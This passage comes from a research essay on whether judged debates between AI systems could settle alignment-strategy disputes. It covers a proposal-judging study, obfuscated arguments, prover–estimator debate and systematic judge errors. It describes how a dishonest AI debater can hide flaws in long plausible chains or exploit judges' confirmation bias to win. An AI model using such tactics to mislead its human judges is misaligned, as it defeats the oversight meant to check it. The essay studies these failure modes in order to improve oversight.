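Guessing would produce agreement about 50% of the time. Experienced researchers as a group agreed about that often, and discussion did not help. Baig and colleagues report a rise from 53% to 68%, but they compare all the researchers before the discussion with only the most confident ones after it. Among the confident researchers, agreement rose by nine points on about 70 comparisons, which could be chance. If the rise is real, researchers may have learned from the discussion which of their opinions deserved confidence, as well as changing their opinions.

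Transcripts of the discussions suggest why so much disagreement remained. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can correct. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success. The differences in expectations resemble the differences in priors that kept Christiano and Yudkowsky from agreeing, even though these discussions were about projects meant to last only four months.

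To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time on the 92 pairs that remained. A more common calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of those pairs. Both figures describe the easy cases, and on ordinary pairs there was hardly any expert consensus for a model to match.

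The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% of the time when it reasoned little. The other models' scores were within the range expected from guessing. Many changed their answer depending on which proposal came first, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18.

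Baig and colleagues point out that two of these, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, random guessing can score from about 40% to 60%, so small differences between models mean little. But the results give no evidence that models skilled as agents also judge research proposals well.

The test may also have been unfair to both the people and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Another reader wondered about letting several AI agents debate the proposals first, since the researchers had been able to talk to each other. Baig and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show whether a judged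 debate would help.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict which proposals these researchers prefer. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results, and the ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. If they share a mistaken view of what matters in alignment, a model that judged the proposals more accurately would score lower for disagreeing with them.

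*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models on outcomes. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments one after another and draws conclusions, while a separate AI writes the code. Its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best human expert's result. On eight problems typical of AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Models are therefore already better than experts at one kind of research judgement, where each experiment soon shows whether the last choice was good. Sherburn also counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal does not test this because it supplies the problem.

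## What carries over from human disputes to debates between AI systems

Someone who has followed the public debates on alignment strategy may well doubt that AI systems could settle the same questions by debating them. The inference has three premises:

1. Able and motivated people argued about alignment strategy for years with no time limit, and informed onlookers still do not share a verdict.
2. The questions themselves were the obstacle, so more skilful or clearer debaters would have done no better.
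3. AI debaters would argue about the same questions in front of a person, or in front of a model trained to judge as people do.

If all three are true, a judged debate between AI systems is unlikely to pick out the right strategy reliably.

A judged debate can reach a correct verdict even if stubborn debaters never agree, but disagreement among onlookers is still a problem. If informed readers split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, either 60% or 40% of them are right, and neither figure is high enough to train an AI on their verdicts. However, nobody had selected or trained these readers as judges.

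The best evidence for the second premise comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, in which each side could describe the other's best arguments but barely changed its own views. So clearer explanation alone may not help. But AI debaters would also differ from people in ways other than how clearly they explain their arguments.

### What AI debaters could do that people could not

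People can decline to answer, as Yudkowsky did about ideas he thought too dangerous to share. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes rules that penalize evasion, developed in trials with human debaters and judges. Each side states its claims and objects to the other's, and the next round is about one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a debater can't steer the discussion away from a weak point.

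Another of their rules deals with ambiguity. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which point is now in dispute, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Nobody could do this with Hanson and Yudkowsky, whose readers were still arguing fifteen years later about what the two had meant by AI systems exchanging knowledge.

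Trained debaters can also narrow a dispute until a judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a single call to a software library, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The opponent answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can then look up the version without having to understand the program.

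In theory, this greatly reduces the judge's work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a calculation of s elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits. This limit applies only to the judge's work, and the debaters may have to do far more.

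Narrowing works because it ends in something the judge can check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates this with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, one pixel each player chooses. In informal play, the honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions. But if only the players have seen how a coin landed, the judge has nothing to check and a debate is useless.

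Some disputes about takeoff concern facts a judge can check, such as how far AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, while others depend on outcomes nobody can observe yet. When the judge can't check any step, narrowing the dispute produces a shorter claim that is no easier to judge. Following every branch of the argument doesn't help either if every branch ends in a claim the judge can't check. Cross-examination still exposes contradictions, but two opposed views can both be consistent.

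Being able to run experiments helps more, because an experiment can turn a matter of opinion into something the judge can check. Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much researchers can learn about dangerous systems from weak, controllable ones. AI debaters could train a series of models and test whether safety methods that work on the smaller ones still work on the larger ones. That would narrow the disagreement, but it wouldn't show what happens with the first system that nobody can control. Carlsmith (2025) says in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that having people think about the result is a comparatively weak test of conceptual research, but he is hopeful that automated experiments could improve the methods people use to evaluate it.

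### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even if a judge could check any single step, a debate might fail because neither debater knows which step to check. Barnes and Christiano met this problem in trials where people debated physics questions, such as how a ball on a string behaves. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, a long chain of plausible steps to a conclusion that both debaters know is false.

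Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published its factors. The honest debater runs a standard test that shows the number isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the proof of the test must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a real judge, who could learn that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They found no such clue in the physics arguments.

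One recipe for an obfuscated argument works for almost any answer. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest person would say. The debater then argues for that subclaim in the same way, and keeps repeating the process. If the original answer is false, the debater soon has many false but reasonable-sounding assumptions to defend it with.

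The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each ran to more than twenty steps with most of its branches unfinished. A judge who is 99% sure of each of sixty independent steps should be only 55% sure that all of them hold (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Checking individual steps may not distinguish an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because almost all of its steps are correct too.

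Barnes and Christiano trace the difficulty to the difference between knowing something by reasoning in steps and knowing it by generalising from many examples. A debate tests only the step-by-step reasoning. Experts are often justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to justify that much confidence to a layperson in steps the layperson can check. The same problem came up in the public debates, where Yudkowsky listed patterns learned from experience as one cause of lasting disagreement.

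Each side in the public debates believed its own conclusion, so the debates were not obfuscated in the strict sense. But an onlooker was in much the same position as the judge in the physics trials. Shah, for example, followed the steps of Yudkowsky's argument without being convinced. A reader can't tell from an exchange like that whether the argument is sound or has a flaw that Shah couldn't find.

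### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address the problem with a protocol that doesn't require the honest side to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, answers a question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In the next round, she breaks that subclaim into smaller ones and Bob estimates their probabilities. She gains if his new estimates imply that the earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply an error in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

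Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can reject her conclusion without finding the flaw by saying that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true but that they are certainly not all true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, his next estimate will be off by about one point. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

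The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. They then prove two results for a debate of depth d:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
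- For any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most a/ρ^(d+1) plus a small margin, where a is the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computation than she does.

If Alice answers 70% of questions correctly, her average payoff can therefore be little more than 70% of what she would be guaranteed if she were always right. If training maximises her payoff, it should push her towards correct answers.

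The second result holds even for unstable arguments, which makes the method safer but less useful. If Alice knows the truth but can defend it only with a fragile argument, she loses. The results also concern averages over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to train him, because the procedure that constructs him requires access to the true answers. The bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

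An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and two of them led the work on a successor. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims to pursue. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other does.

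Their example is a claim that is true if most published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, she can be wrong about the majority only if at least a sixth of all the papers don't support the claim as she says. A paper Bob picks at random from her two-thirds is then a false one at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all fifty. The same reasoning covers other ways of combining subclaims:

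| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of papers, when Alice says two-thirds support it | 4 | At least 1 in 4 |
| A majority of papers, when Alice says 50 of 99 support it | 50 | At least 1 in 50 |
| All of ten subclaims | 10 | At least 1 in 10 |
| Any one of ten subclaims, when Alice says all are true | 1 | Certain, since all ten are false |

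The reduction in search multiplies with each level. With 99 papers at each of three levels, a full search would cover 970,299 claims, but if ρ is 4 at every level, Bob reaches a false claim in at least one debate out of 64. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only ask human judges questions and take their answers as given.

### Whether arguments about strategy are stable

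Some arguments about alignment strategy look stable. For example, Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden jump in AI ability matches the last row of the table, because he thought any one of several independent routes would be enough to cause it. A mathematical proof matches the row above, because one false line invalidates the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could check mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and use the debate protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

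But both protocols assume that everyone knows how the subclaims combine. Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the rule at the start and that people can easily verify it. The participants in the 2023 study did not agree on such a rule. The sceptics listed things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to be doomed, while the concerned participants listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Each side could therefore defend its conclusion with an argument of the most stable kind. A debate about the subclaims would not address which list to use.

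Rejecting an argument is also less safe in alignment strategy than elsewhere. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to remain after any amount of reflection, and think an AI that recognises one can usually fall back on doing nothing while people deliberate further. That is sensible for most decisions, but one of the main disputes in alignment strategy is whether developers should wait.

### What proponents ask of the judge

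All of these theorems treat the human answer at the end of the debate as correct. Irving and Askell call debate an amplifier that would make a good judge better and could make a biased judge worse. They guess that debate works above some threshold of ability, but say this is only intuition and that nobody knows whether people are above it. In one of their informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the expert who was lying. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In a second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

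Buhl and colleagues sketched how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe. They compare a debate to a single game of Go, which is evidence about who is the better player even though it follows only one of countless possible lines of play. Likewise, one debate is supposed to show who would have won if judges had considered every argument and counterargument. This helps only if that exhaustive debate would reach the truth, and they give two reasons why it might not. The first is that some truths may be hard to defend by deduction, and they say this is especially plausible for research taste and research plans. The second is that some falsehoods may be easy to defend, for instance by using a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere. "Slow takeoff" would be easy to misuse this way. Cross-examination guards against this trick, but the prover–estimator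 protocol doesn't include it.

Their argument also covers only settings where serious harm takes many bad actions, so a low error rate is good enough. A company can tolerate a few wrong answers about how to run experiments. But it asks far fewer questions about strategy, and a single wrong answer to "Is the next model safe to build?" could be enough to cause serious harm.

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to wash out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. The difference is easy to see with numbers. Suppose a judge picks the right side in 60% of debates, and a developer runs 25 debates on the same question and takes the majority verdict. If the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

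Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed from k = 13 to 25, which is about 85%.

Now suppose that the judge is right on 60% of questions, and that on the other 40% every debate triggers the same error. All 25 debates on a question then end the same way, and the majority is right 60% of the time. In between is a judge who always errs on 30% of questions and makes independent errors on the rest, with the same 60% accuracy in a single debate:

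| Debates per question | Independent errors | Always wrong on 30% of questions | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 70% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 70% | 60% |

A developer who measured only accuracy over one or five debates could not tell the first two judges apart. Agreement between debates is not reassuring either. If a judge's errors are independent, the 25 verdicts typically split about 15 to 10, whereas a judge who makes the same error every time returns a unanimous verdict, right or wrong. Buhl and colleagues propose accepting an important research paper only if it passes every one of several debates, but repeating the debate does not strengthen this check if the judge makes the same error each time.

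Training AI debaters to win may push judges towards the worse argument. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train AI on human approval, the mistakes that remain are the ones people are least likely to catch. A debater trained to win would likewise tend to find whatever arguments the judge is prone to believe and reuse them in later debates. Confirmation bias is one weakness it could exploit, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that biases like it can lead to systematic errors in judging AI.

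Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with combining evidence. Ten papers might each suggest that a new model isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, their conclusions can all be wrong. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, even if each is correct on its own terms. They say that existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. Irving, a co-author, also co-invented debate as a method for AI safety.

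### Which kind of error a prior resembles

A judge's prior is much more like the shared error than the independent ones, because the judge brings the same prior to every debate. In the earlier example, evidence of 10 to 1 moved the sceptic from 0.1% to 1% and the worried person from 25% to 77%. Suppose each of them judges 25 separate debates on whether catastrophe is more likely than not, and hears evidence of that strength every time. The sceptic votes no in all 25 and the worried person votes yes in all 25, so the result depends entirely on who is judging.

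Using many judges helps if their priors are spread around a sensible value. But people who know enough to judge alignment strategy mostly come from a few communities with shared habits of thought, so whoever selects the panel may largely determine the verdict. Asking judges how strongly the evidence favours one side, instead of which side is right, would keep their priors out of the verdict. They could still disagree about what each theory predicts, which is what kept Yudkowsky and his opponents from agreeing about results like AlphaGo Zero.

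Some errors about strategy are closer to the independent kind. A fresh debate could well correct the misreadings and gaps in knowledge that divided some of the researchers in the TASTE study, but repeating the debate would mostly not change their different expectations about how well a technique would generalise.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for handling human errors when no one knows where they are. Bob may overwrite the human judge's answers to a small share of all questions, say 1%, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive that many errors wherever they occur. Irving notes that the share must be measured over a particular set of questions, because people may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet while trained debaters keep bringing them the other 1%. A commenter added that Bob could use all his overwrites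 on the answers that matter to the question being debated. Questions about takeoff are a tiny fraction of those people can answer, so Bob could overwrite all the judge's answers to them, and Alice could not win a debate about foom even if she were right.
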